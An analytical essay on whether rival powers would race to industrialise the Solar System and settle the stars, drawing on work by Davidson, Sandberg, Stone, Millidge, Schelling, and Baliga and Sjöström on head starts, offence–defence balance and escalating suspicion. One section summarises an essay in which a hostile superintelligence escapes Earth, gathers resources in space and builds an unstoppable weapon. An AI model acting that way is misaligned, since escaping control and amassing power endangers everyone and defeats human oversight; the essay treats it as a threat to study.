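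Davidson gives more weight to imitation by other countries. In the Forethought essay, he tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A country at the frontier has to discover things that others can then imitate. American AI companies would also make a lot of money by running factories abroad, so many of the first self-copying robots might belong to other countries. A bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips might be able to stop the spread, as might a small group that had seized power.

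A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected copying to become much harder once AI systems do all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. A frightened rival might well take one of these steps.

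Davidson argues that technology presumably stops improving at some point, and that countries that are behind then catch up. But a country with 90 percent of world output will keep its lead if it has claimed 90 percent of the Solar System by then. This is true even if the first mover's share of space is no larger than its share of the world economy, and Davidson leaves open whether it would be larger. A leader that expects others to catch up therefore has a reason to launch while its lead is largest, and a rival that understands this has a reason to launch before then.

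Stone answered that growth on Earth would eventually slow down or reach a limit. One limit is waste heat, which alone would warm the planet by about one degree if people used a hundred times as much energy as they do now. In the example of the two economies, though, the larger one reached 93 percent after growing only 25-fold. So Davidson could be right that the contest would end on Earth, if the leader could keep its technology to itself. If it couldn't, several powers would still be competing when energy on Earth ran short, and Stone's second contest would begin. Stone acknowledged that the second contest might matter very little.

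### Whether anyone would have a head start

Kokotajlo, a commenter, objected that no lead would open up because every faction with the technology would start at once. Kokotajlo thought a one-year gap would indeed be decisive, so no faction would allow it, and compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

This is a good reason to doubt that one power will win by surprise, but it does little to reassure powers that want to deliberate. If everyone starts together because nobody dares to start late, the result is the race they hoped to avoid. If several powers did agree to wait, the first to break the agreement would start alone, opening the gap that Kokotajlo rules out.

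Even powers that started on the same day would have very different launch capacities. SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the mass put into orbit worldwide every year since 2023, according to its share prospectus, which the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026) quotes. In 2025 it launched about 2,200 tons. If a first mover set up its industry with 100 tons of equipment, a rival four years behind would have to launch 8,000 tons, about three times what the whole world launched in 2025.

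This imbalance could grow. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, published notes on a podcast with Davidson and Avi Parrack, who had studied space expansion there. They discussed why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 percent of global launch capacity. They also discussed the advantages of industrialising the Solar System first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and the use of material that nobody has to lift from Earth. Using that material would make rockets matter less over time, because a power needs few further launches once its factories can copy themselves. A rival that has yet to start still needs many.

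### Expanding so that an enemy cannot

A power might also expand because it fears what others could build from resources it leaves unclaimed. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short online essay, describes a world with several superintelligent AI systems. The friendly ones answer to governments, companies or armies that have no interest in settling space. A hostile one escapes from Earth, gathers resources in space and builds a weapon that no defence on Earth can stop. The essay concludes that if resources can give a decisive advantage, defenders must use enough of them to beat any weapon someone could make from the rest.

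The same reasoning applies to rival states, and it could lead a power to expand even if it had no other use for the resources. How much it would have to occupy depends on the offence–defence balance. Let b be the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each unit that a defender spends, and let s be the defender's share of all resources. The defender can hold out against an enemy that controls everything else if

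bs ≥ 1 − s, or s ≥ 1 / (1 + b).

If defence takes a quarter of the resources that attack does, a power is safe with a fifth of all resources, so up to five powers can be safe at once. If attack and defence take equal resources, each power needs half, so only two can be safe. If attack takes even slightly less than defence, each power needs more than half, so no two can be safe at once. Each can then make itself safe only by leaving the others unsafe, as in the worst of the four worlds that Jervis described.

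A reader of the essay doubted that attack from space would be so easy. Large, thin structures are fragile, and a defender on Earth might wreck one for far less than it cost to build, at least until the enemy had grown much more powerful. The author tended to agree but thought the argument still held, because an enemy could build farther out.

The essay's rule is probably too demanding, because it counts everything an enemy could ever build rather than what the enemy could build before someone stopped it. An industry that doubles every 0.63 years only triples in a year, so defenders who kept a close watch could stop it while leaving nearly all of the Solar System unclaimed. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and the case for occupying resources in advance would be much stronger. However, a fleet ready to stop anyone from building in space could itself look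 like the first stage of a claim.

### Could the first to leave shut the others in?

A first mover's lead would be far more secure if it could keep everyone else on Earth. It could try to do this by setting up a self-sustaining base in space and then filling Earth's orbit with so much debris that no rival could get through. Fin Moorhouse examined this scenario in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, and thought it more likely than not that rivals' rockets would eventually get through.

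Debris threatens rockets less than satellites, because rockets cross the dangerous region in minutes while satellites stay in it for years. Moorhouse estimates that at today's levels of debris, a collision would end about one launch in two million. Even a severe chain of accidental collisions would be very unlikely to make leaving Earth impractical. Moorhouse is more worried about deliberate pollution of orbit, but better shielding could probably protect rockets from most of it.

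A power would also find it hard to do this quickly or in secret. Other countries would notice and try to stop it, and they could launch their own craft while they still could. Those craft would only have to delay the first mover, not found a rival industry. Moorhouse adds that a power strong enough to overcome the resistance of every other country would have little need for such a scheme, because it could take control of Earth instead. Starting from a base on the Moon would avoid some of this resistance, but Moorhouse judges it much less practical.

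A failed attempt could still do great harm by destroying the satellites that warn of missile launches and help countries check that others are keeping arms-control agreements. Powers already afraid of each other would then have less evidence of what their rivals were doing. Moorhouse expects that losing these satellites would be destabilising, partly because a nuclear first strike could become more tempting.

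The Forethought note leaves open whether a first mover could keep rivals out by means other than debris. Moorhouse did not study direct interference with launches, which could be far more effective. A first mover also might not need to block its rivals, since it could grow faster than they do.

In a podcast described in Forethought's newsletter, Parrack and Davidson considered whether the United States could use its lead in rockets to lock rivals out of space, and how they might fight back. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them. Other countries could not count on that restraint, and their best chance of getting into space would come before those means were ready.

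## Whether launching first wins the stars

A head start matters less over longer distances. On a journey across the galaxy, a slightly faster probe can leave centuries after a slower one and still arrive first. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) works out what this means for two groups that start from the same place and each try to claim as much of the universe as they can.

### The richer group arrives first

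Sandberg assumes that both groups have reached the limits of technology, that they can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency, and that neither can take what the other has already claimed. Each group makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them. This gives the probes a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. A group that makes half its matter into probes can launch them at 87 percent of the speed of light, or 0.87c. If it uses only a quarter, they travel at 0.97c.

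Suppose group A has two units of matter, group B has one, and each sends half a unit of probes to the same stars. A's probes travel at 0.97c and B's at 0.87c, so A arrives first at every star. B could send fewer, faster probes to a few especially good stars, but A can do the same if it sees what B is doing. Sandberg concludes that when everything is visible, the richer group wins, though it may have to leave some of its targets for later.

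B's best chance is therefore to launch early without A noticing, and the head start it needs grows with distance. Over 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy, A's probes take 103,300 years and B's take 115,500, so B would need a secret head start of about 12,200 years. To reach the nearest star first, 4.25 light years away, B would need a little over six months. If A were only 10 percent richer than B, the head starts needed would be 3,200 years and seven weeks. A weaker power could plausibly win some nearby stars by launching secretly, but it could hardly win the whole galaxy that way.

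Equal powers have no such margin. If their probes are equally fast, the power that launches first reaches every star first, however distant the star.

### How long a power can afford to wait

A power that waits can still win if it uses the time to get faster. Suppose a rival's probe leaves now at speed v₁, and the cautious power's probe leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂. With the distance D in light years and speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the rival's probe arrives after D/v₁ years and the later one after d + D/v₂ years. The later probe arrives first if

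d < D(1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

Increasing speed from 0.80c to 0.81c saves about 1,540 years over 100,000 light years, so waiting for that improvement is worthwhile if the wait is shorter than that. The table also gives the longest wait that any increase in speed could make up for, which is set by the speed of light.

| Distance | Wait made up by going from 0.80c to 0.81c | Longest possible wait against a rival at 0.80c | Longest possible wait against a rival at 0.99c |
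|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 light years (nearest star) | 24 days | 1.1 years | 16 days |
| 200 light years | 3.1 years | 50 years | 2 years |
| 100,000 light years (across the galaxy) | 1,540 years | 25,000 years | 1,010 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda galaxy) | 38,600 years | 625,000 years | 25,300 years |

The same rule can be used to calculate the region a cautious power would lose by waiting. If it waited ten years and raised its speed from 0.80c to 0.81c, its rival would reach every star within about 650 light years first. Sandberg puts the density of resources at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, so this region would contain about 4.5 million stars, less than a hundredth of one percent of those in the galaxy.

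This should reassure a power that wants ten years to deliberate, as long as its probes improve in that time and its rival's don't. But a rival that launched early could later send a second wave with the same improvements, which would arrive at the same time as the deliberating power's probes. Technology also stops improving at some point. Sandberg suggests that competing groups might rationally wait until then, but the richer one would then win, so the weaker one would have a reason to launch sooner. Powers with advanced AI might reach that point in a few years, after which waiting would no longer make anyone's probes faster.

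### Gathering resources before the long trip

A group can also travel faster by first collecting energy from nearby stars. Sandberg describes a race to a destination 200 light years away. The richer group starts with 80 percent of a solar system's resources, launches at once at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c if it launches at once, and would arrive after 361 years. If it first spreads through the surrounding space, gathers resources and puts them all into one fast launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40.

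The poorer group wins only because the richer one makes what Sandberg calls a "major strategic mistake". The richer group could have sent faster probes to the same nearby sites, claimed them, and then launched from there.

The model also assumes that resources are spread evenly through space, but in 7 years at 0.55c a group covers only 3.9 light years, not far enough to reach a single star. The winning margin of 26 years is also shorter than the roughly 40 years that Armstrong and Sandberg earlier estimated a settler would need to put a new system to use. Over millions of light years, neither problem would matter much, because a short period of gathering gains far more time than it takes.

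None of this helps a power that wants to deliberate before anyone claims anything. A group that leaves late for the distant stars uses the delay to take the nearby ones, which also requires launching. If a rival gathers resources while a cautious power only deliberates, the rival becomes the richer of the two.

Jordan Stone makes a similar argument about the first step. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one power heads straight for Alpha Centauri while another builds a Dyson swarm at home. Stone expects the second to send probes across the galaxy sooner, more cheaply and with less risk. The ship to Alpha Centauri would probably need a laser in the Solar System to push it, and perhaps to slow it down on arrival. A rival that came to dominate the Solar System could block the beam, leaving the ship to fly past its destination. Stone thinks it would be extremely hard to make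 the trip in much less than a century with ordinary rockets.

A power could therefore stay calm if it saw a rival send a single ship to another star. It would have much more to fear from a rival building collectors around the Sun.

### Where an early start does win

In Sandberg's model, the richer group can always use more energy to go faster, but in practice extra energy eventually stops helping. At 0.87c, the thin gas between the stars would strike the front of a probe with about 34 times the power of sunlight at Earth. A cube-shaped probe one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, although a long thin one could go faster. Dust grains are another danger, and heavier probes survive them better.

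The need to stop could lower a probe's maximum speed. By Sandberg's formula, a probe that brakes with a fusion rocket must weigh about 64,000 times as much as its payload if it is traveling at 0.87c, but only about 100 times as much at 0.5c. A probe would not need this fuel if it could brake another way, for instance with a magnetic sail that drags against the gas between the stars.

Rival powers could reach these limits quickly, because launching small probes takes little energy by the standards of a Dyson swarm. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in the Forethought paper that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 0.99c would take, at minimum, less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. A power with a thousandth of a Dyson swarm could supply that in about 4 hours, and a rival with twice as much energy could do so in about 2. Because the extra energy saves only two hours, the launch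 date matters more than how much energy each power has.

Sandberg expects launching to become a gamble once both groups have reached the speed limit. Each side may send probes that will probably fail, hoping that one gets through or that the rival's probes break down on the way, and this makes going first more tempting.

A group can also escape a rival permanently by settling where the rival can never reach it. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even light leaving here now would never reach anything more than about 15 billion light years away. With a large enough head start, a group could settle beyond its rival's reach even if it travelled more slowly. If both travel at the same speed, though, a lead of a few years puts only a shell a few light years thick beyond the follower's reach.

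Sandberg points out that coordination becomes impossible to enforce over large distances, so space settlers need ground rules before they lose contact. If one power's probes leave before such rules exist, a rival can't expect to impose them later and may decide to send settlers of its own.

### Who can hold a star system

Arriving first is worth much less if someone else can take the star system later. Sandberg assumes that nobody can, partly because a desperate defender could destroy whatever the invader came for, so the invader would have spent resources and gained nothing. That threat deters a power that wants the system's resources, but not one that attacks because it fears what its rival might build there, since destroying the system would serve its purpose.

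Strong defence normally eases a security dilemma. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that the mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage is worsening the dilemma in Earth's orbit today, because it leads states to rule out policies that could reassure their rivals. Around unclaimed stars, however, strong defence mainly benefits whoever arrives first.

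Stone offers a number for the balance between two star systems that each have a Dyson swarm. It is about 1:5 in favour of defence, and perhaps as high as 1:20. At 1:5, a defender needs a fifth of its swarm to hold off an equal neighbour that attacks with everything it has. Stone presents this as a personal opinion. The reasons given for it in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* are mostly about distance:

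- A debris field around the system would absorb the leading edge of an attack and give the defender time to move equipment out of the way.
- An attacker 100 light years away sees the defender as it was a century ago, and has to wait another century after a strike lands to learn whether it worked. The defender could have rebuilt by then.
- Replacing damaged collectors probably costs less than sending beams or missiles between stars.
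- Destroying a swarm is not enough, because the attacker also has to occupy the system and keep it.

Under the rule used earlier for the Solar System, a power is safe if it holds at least 1/(1 + b) of all resources. If b = 5, a power with a sixth of the stars could hold out against everyone else combined. If b = 20, it would need less than a twentieth. A power that cared only about its own safety could therefore let a rival take most of the galaxy. But a power that wanted a say in what happens to the stars would lose that say over every system its rival reached first. Stronger defence therefore gives a power less to fear from waiting if it only wants to be safe, but more to fear if it wants that say.

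MacAskill and Moorhouse mean the second kind of loss when they warn in the Forethought paper that the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

The most detailed case for strong defence concerns whole galaxies. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each under a civilisation that uses the energy of its entire galaxy. The attacker has three main weapons:

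- **Lasers** arrive without warning and could vaporise a planet. But the attacker aims at where things were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars are still easy to hit after that long. Habitats that change course at random are not.
- **Fast projectiles** can steer towards moving targets. They travel slower than light, however, so an alert defender might see them coming, and it only has to push them slightly off course.
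- **Invasion ships** have to slow down in full view of the defender and then fight a civilisation that has all its industry close by.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would need far fewer resources than its attacker, and that later arrivals would find it very hard to dislodge whoever settled a galaxy first. Millidge therefore considers it very important for civilisations to settle early. Rob Wiblin, who retold the argument in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, added that a brief settlement phase might determine almost entirely how the universe is divided in the long term.

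Rival powers from Earth would meet at neighbouring stars long before they met in separate galaxies. Millidge finds that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between stars than between galaxies, with only a small advantage for the defender. At the distance of the nearest star, an attacker's aim would be 8.5 years out of date, compared with 5 million years at the distance of Andromeda. A projectile travelling at 0.9c would give less than six months' warning even if the defender saw it leave, compared with more than 250,000 years from Andromeda.

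Lasers also spread out less over shorter distances. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned web critique of Millidge's essay, objects that he badly underestimates how wide a laser would have to be to hit a small target in another galaxy. By the critique's formula, focusing infrared light on a spot 300 kilometres in radius at that range would take a mirror or laser array almost two-thirds as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, though the critique itself gives a figure more than a hundred times larger. Between neighbouring stars, a width of about 160 kilometres would be enough.

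According to the critique, defence probably does win between galaxies, but Millidge's argument is circular because it assumes two equally matched sides. Newly settled systems would rarely be equally matched, because one side might have been settled for decades when the other had just arrived.

Stone expects attackers to have the advantage at first, because settlers need time to build defences and fights between spacecraft favour the attacker. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, this vulnerable period lasts about 20 years, until the settlers have a simple Dyson swarm.

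A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 8.5 years to reach the nearest star. A rival whose probe travels at 0.99c could launch 24 years later and still arrive before the first probe's 20-year vulnerable period ended. A cautious power could therefore let its rival go first and keep a real chance of contesting the system, though it would have to fight for it. If industry doubled every month instead of every year, the vulnerable period might last only a few years, and the second power would have to launch almost immediately after the first.

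An attacker that only wanted to kill people would have an easier task. Stone notes that the attacker could spray radiation over a wide area, but an AI running a swarm might survive this and keep fighting. This gives AI a large advantage over living settlers in such a war, so a power that plans to send people has more reason to worry about who its neighbours will be.

### Would settled worlds fear each other?

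Strong defence might not bring peace even after every star had an owner. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, argued in a 2018 Nautilus article that settling space could make human extinction more likely, because distant worlds would fall into a security dilemma. In his view, evolution and technology would turn their inhabitants into different species with different minds and ideologies. These species would struggle to understand each other's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious.

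On Earth, governments and courts can stop such fears from turning into violence between citizens. Torres thinks this is impossible in space because the distances are too great for any police force to respond in time. A message sent in 2018 to Gliese 581 d, a planet about 20 light years away, would arrive in 2038. A ship that left the same year and travelled at a quarter of the speed of light would get there in about 2098, and news of its arrival wouldn't reach Earth until 2118.

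Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because with so many civilisations a victim might not know who had attacked it, and because new weapons have often outpaced defences. A peaceful civilisation might then strike first because it worried that another would attack one day.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. Plunder would be pointless, he argued, because defenders could destroy the loot and attackers could take billions of undefended stars instead. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs would need far fewer resources to do so by radio than by war.

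Ćirković also rejects the idea that distance rules out government everywhere. He argues that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. He does not expect humanity's descendants to keep the aggression that natural selection gave their ancestors.

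This is a good answer to the fear of conquest, but Torres's frightened world wants to remove a threat rather than conquer anyone, and it would gain nothing from an undefended star elsewhere. Ćirković also gives no calculation to support an advantage of orders of magnitude, and Millidge's more detailed analysis finds only a small one between neighbouring systems. If Millidge is right, Torres's argument is strongest for close neighbours, the same ones Ćirković thinks a common government could reach.

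Ćirković also argues that if Torres were right about war in space, a humanity that stayed on Earth would be an easy target for any aggressive alien species that had already spread. By the same reasoning, a power that expected its rival's colonies to become hostile might try to settle enough stars to defend itself, or try to stop the rival from leaving at all. The rival would have reason to fear either response.

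### What a race would waste

A race might also use up much of what the powers were competing for. In a 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson argued that competition would push settlers to devote more and more of their resources to further settlement. As Sandberg explains, Hanson imagined settlers making short hops from star to star. Over many generations, those who devoted the most resources to moving on would come to dominate the frontier.

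Sandberg expects much less waste, because probes could make very long journeys with few stops, leaving little time for such pressures to build up. The energy of one solar system, used with perfect efficiency, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 0.96c to every star in the reachable universe. Even a speed that gave each probe 100 million times as much energy as at 0.87c would only require gathering resources from a region 464 times as wide, which would still be a very small part of the universe.

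That result holds only if no group has a reason to send more probes than it needs. Sandberg makes an exception for groups that have reached the speed limit and send extra probes as "lottery tickets". Rival powers with Dyson swarms could easily end up in that position.

A simple contest shows how expensive the lottery could become. Suppose a star system is worth V, and a power that spends x on probes while its rival spends y has a chance x/(x + y) of getting it. The power's expected gain is

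xV/(x + y) − x,

and if both powers make the best reply to each other, each spends V/4. Between them they burn half the value of the system. With ten equal powers, the total rises to 90 percent. Hanson could therefore turn out to be right about the waste even if the journeys are as long as Sandberg expects, because the cost comes from the rivalry and not from the number of stops. An agreement on who gets which system would save nearly all of it.

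Even the winners would have to keep defending themselves. Stone thinks every system would need a permanent debris field and constant surveillance, since a beam that arrives without warning could destroy one without them. Sandberg mentions a potentially far greater drawback. On one theory, a civilisation that waits until the universe is much colder could do up to 10³⁰ times as much with the same resources. Rivals who used their resources early for fear of losing them would give that up.

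Stone worries most that a single settlement could destroy all the others. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists dangers that could spread across a galaxy, including self-replicating weapons, a hostile superintelligence and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, and Stone gives it a 50 percent chance of being physically possible. Stone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible, and puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilisation at 75 percent.

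The argument then rests on numbers. If each of n independent settlements has a probability q of setting off such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With Stone's illustrative figure of one in a million per settlement, the chance reaches 50 percent at about 693,000 settlements. Settling the 4.5 million stars that a rival with a ten-year lead could reach first would bring it to 99 percent. Each new settlement adds to this danger, even though spreading out protects people from local disasters such as asteroid impacts.

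All these probabilities are guesses, and the formula treats settlements as independent. Settlements with the same safeguards could be much safer than the formula implies, or could all fail together. Stone is about 60 percent sure that such dangers are real and would be inevitable under some kinds of uncoordinated expansion, and thinks any system for preventing them has to exist before the first ships leave.

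A power that took this danger seriously would be less willing to launch. Suppose the danger takes two points off every outcome in the earlier example in which anyone launches. Launching alone is then worth 6 instead of 8, a mutual race 2 instead of 4, and waiting while the rival launches −1 instead of 1. The gap L stays at 3, because staying at home gives no protection from a disaster that spreads across the galaxy. But g doubles to 4, which raises the launch threshold from 40 to 57 percent.

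Those numbers are based on the assumption that a launch is equally dangerous whoever makes it. A power that trusted itself but not its rivals to keep settlements under control might decide it was safest to reach the stars first.

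## How suspicion spreads to powers that want to wait

A power usually has to guess how likely its rival is to launch, which depends partly on how frightened the rival is. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Schelling asked whether a temptation too small on its own to make either man shoot could grow, through fear of the other's fear, until both did.

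In his first model it could not. Fear of the other side's fear either added nothing or made war certain. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident, and both sides knew both chances. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim −0.5. In the symbols of the launch game, g and L are both 0.5, so the threshold is 50 percent. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, neither has a reason to attack on purpose, and each can see this about the other, so neither has anything further to fear. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side expects this and attacks too.

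Schelling found several ways to bring the spiral back, and in each of them a side becomes more dangerous as its fear grows. A nervous man becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, which frightens the man facing him. A committee whose members have different breaking points becomes more likely to vote for an attack as the danger grows. A government that relies on an imperfect warning system may decide to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives its rival a reason to do the same.

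### How a few aggressors can make everyone arm

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that the spiral can start simply because neither side knows how strongly the other prefers peace, even without nervousness or false alarms.

In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. If only its rival builds, a country loses d. A country that builds incurs a cost c, and gains a small amount µ if its rival has not built. Each country knows only its own c, which can include political and moral reluctance as well as money. Both know the distribution the costs are drawn from, and that every cost is below d. In the launch game's terms, g is c − µ and L is d − c.

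A country with a cost below µ builds whatever its rival does. If µ is small, such countries are rare, but their existence gives a slightly more reluctant country a reason to build too. That country's decision worries the next most reluctant, and so on. Let F(c) be the probability that a country's cost is at or below c. Everyone builds, however small µ is, if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

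For suspicion to spread to every country, there must be enough countries just below each level of reluctance to frighten those at that level into building. Suppose a country loses 10 (d) if it holds back while its rival builds and gains 0.1 (µ) if it builds while its rival holds back, and the cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1.25 percent of countries would build unprovoked. But a 1.25 percent chance of losing 10 is enough to make every country with a cost of up to 0.22 build, which raises the share to 2.8 percent. After 14 rounds of this reasoning, every country builds.

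Whether fear spreads all the way depends on the kind of uncertainty. If both countries know that nearly all costs lie close to some moderate figure, too few countries are close enough to acting on fear for it to spread. Baliga and Sjöström also find that fear cannot spread this way if one side's preferences are public knowledge.

### The same chain in the launch game

Two powers deciding whether to launch can fall into the same trap. Suppose both know that L is 3, but each knows only its own g, because it can't tell how much the other values deliberating first. This differs slightly from Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the private cost applies whatever the rival does. Let g be equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 6. Expansionists, the powers with a negative g, then make up 0.5/6.5, or 7.7 percent, of all powers.

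A power that puts the chance of a rival's launch at p should launch if its g is below pL/(1 − p). Write −a for the bottom of the range, and suppose that every power with a g below some cut-off x launches. Then p is (x + a)/(6 + a), and the new cut-off is

3(x + a)/(6 − x).

At first only the expansionists launch, so x is 0. The formula then gives a cut-off of 0.25, so a few security seekers launch as well, and the next calculation has to include their launches. The table shows the successive results for this range and for a slightly wider one, from −1 to 6, in which 14 percent of powers are expansionists.

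| Round of reasoning | Cut-off, range −0.5 to 6 | Share that launches | Cut-off, range −1 to 6 | Share that launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7.7% | 0 | 14.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 11.5% | 0.50 | 21.4% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 13.7% | 0.82 | 26.0% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 15.0% | 1.05 | 29.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 16.4% | 1.42 | 34.5% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 17.3% | 2.49 | 49.9% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 17.4% | 3.98 | 71.1% |
| 13 | 0.63 | 17.4% | Above 6 | 100% |

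With the narrower range, the chain settles with about 17 percent of powers launching, more than half of them security seekers. With the wider range, it continues until every power launches, which is the only equilibrium, although 86 percent of them would prefer that both wait. Even a power with a g of 6, which could tolerate a 67 percent chance of a rival's launch, ends up launching.

The chain stops only if some cut-off reproduces itself, which requires x² − 3x + 3a = 0. That equation has a solution only if a is at most 0.75, which means that no more than 11.1 percent of powers are expansionists. At exactly that share, a third of all powers launch, but if the share is even slightly higher, they all do. A change of government in one country could therefore matter far more than it seems if it made others think that expansionists were a little more common.

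Even with the narrower range, the calmer outcome is not guaranteed. If each power initially put the other's chance of launching above 44 percent, the same arithmetic would raise the cut-off until everyone launched.

In the wider range, the chain could settle at 23 percent if a late power lost less, so that L was 2 instead of 3. It could also stop if one power's preferences were public, for example if everybody knew that it had a g of 2. Its rival could then expect it to wait, and would launch only if the rival was an expansionist. The known power would face a 14 percent chance of a launch, and it would wait, because waiting at that level of risk requires only a g above 0.5. A power that lets others see how much it values deliberation therefore protects itself, even if it learns nothing about them.

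Few leaders would reason through thirteen rounds. If they all stopped after three, only 29 percent would launch. But governments could also reach the thirteenth round by reacting to one another over several years, with each new precaution making the next one look sensible. A power that took advice from AI systems might reason through all thirteen rounds at once.

### What talking can do

A promise to wait is weak evidence, but Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still help. They let each country announce that it is a dove or a hawk before it decides, with no penalty for lying, and divide countries into three groups by how easily they arm:

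- Normal countries, which are very reluctant to arm, say they are doves and mean it.
- Very tough countries also say they are doves, because that gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival.
- Fairly tough countries say they are hawks. They mainly want to do whatever their rival does, and this announcement removes the doubt.

If both countries make hawkish announcements, they leave each other alone, since each now knows that the other is tough but not a committed aggressor. If one announcement is hawkish and the other dovish, both countries arm. If both are dovish, normal countries stay unarmed and very tough ones arm. Staying unarmed is a gamble for normal countries, but a reasonable one if very tough countries are rare enough. Fairly tough countries are not among those making dovish announcements, so the group has fewer countries close to arming that could spread the fear.

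In the example with d at 10 and µ at 0.1, both countries were certain to arm without talk. With talk, the equations give a 62 percent chance that neither arms, a 23 percent chance that only one does, and about a 15 percent chance that both do. If µ were 0.01, the chance that neither arms would rise to 85 percent.

The scheme is fragile because the countries could just as well ignore each other's announcements, and then all would arm as before. A simpler arrangement, in which every country above some level of toughness called itself a hawk, would also make an arms race certain. Even under the scheme, the very tough countries deceive the normal ones. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval agreement limiting Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, which Hitler signed without intending to keep.

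The biggest doubt in applying Baliga and Sjöström's results on talk to space is whether µ, the advantage of moving first, is small. They warn that the results don't apply if it is large. If industry doubled every month, a power with a six-month head start would win almost the whole Solar System, so many powers might prefer to launch alone. Announcements would be much more useful if growth were slow or if powers had little use for the extra resources.

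### When both powers study the same facts

Some of the uncertainty about space concerns facts that are the same for everyone, such as how soon a Dyson swarm could be built. In another 1993 paper, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed the theory of "global games" for such cases. Each player makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the true payoffs and must consider what the other player's estimate might be.

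Suppose g is the same for both powers, L is 3, and each power's experts estimate g with a small error. A power whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0, in which case the rival launches regardless. Waiting therefore carries about a one-half chance of losing 3 and offers almost no gain, so the power launches. A power with a slightly higher estimate has to worry about a rival in that position, so it launches too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates until they reach L. A power whose estimate is exactly 3 thinks its rival is as likely to launch as to wait, which makes launching and waiting equally good choices.

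Both powers therefore launch whenever their estimates are below 3. If the true value is 2, they launch even if both have measured it almost perfectly and each knows that the other has too. A tiny amount of private doubt is enough to produce this outcome, which is the risk-dominant one in the original example, where g was also 2.

Shared estimates might solve the problem, even though better private ones don't. Baliga and Sjöström cite later work showing that a precise enough public signal can make a peaceful outcome possible again. A joint technical assessment could therefore do more good than two excellent secret ones, provided each power knew the other had read and accepted it.

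### When strength deters and when it invites pre-emption

Chassang and Padro i Miquel use a global game to separate two motives for attack: a predatory motive, which is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, and a pre-emptive motive, which is the loss avoided by attacking an opponent that is also attacking (L in the launch game). If both sides know the payoffs exactly, peace is possible as long as neither has a predatory motive. But if each side has even slight private doubts about them, the pre-emptive motive matters just as much, so peace between equal powers depends on whether g is larger than L.

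The table gives numbers for their contrast between moderately and extremely destructive weapons. It starts from the original example, in which waiting together is worth 10. The payoffs in the last two rows are only illustrative.

| Weapons in space | T: launch alone | P: both launch | S: wait while the rival launches | g | L | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
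| Able to cripple whoever is late | 7 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Able to ruin everyone | −5 | −5.5 | −6 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

In the middle row, L rises by more than g, so the threshold falls. Jordan Stone worries about a swarm that could burn a rival's half-built swarm, which would belong in this row. In the last row, it hardly matters who moves first, so L almost disappears. In general, weapons make peace between equals more secure if they lower T + P by more than they lower S.

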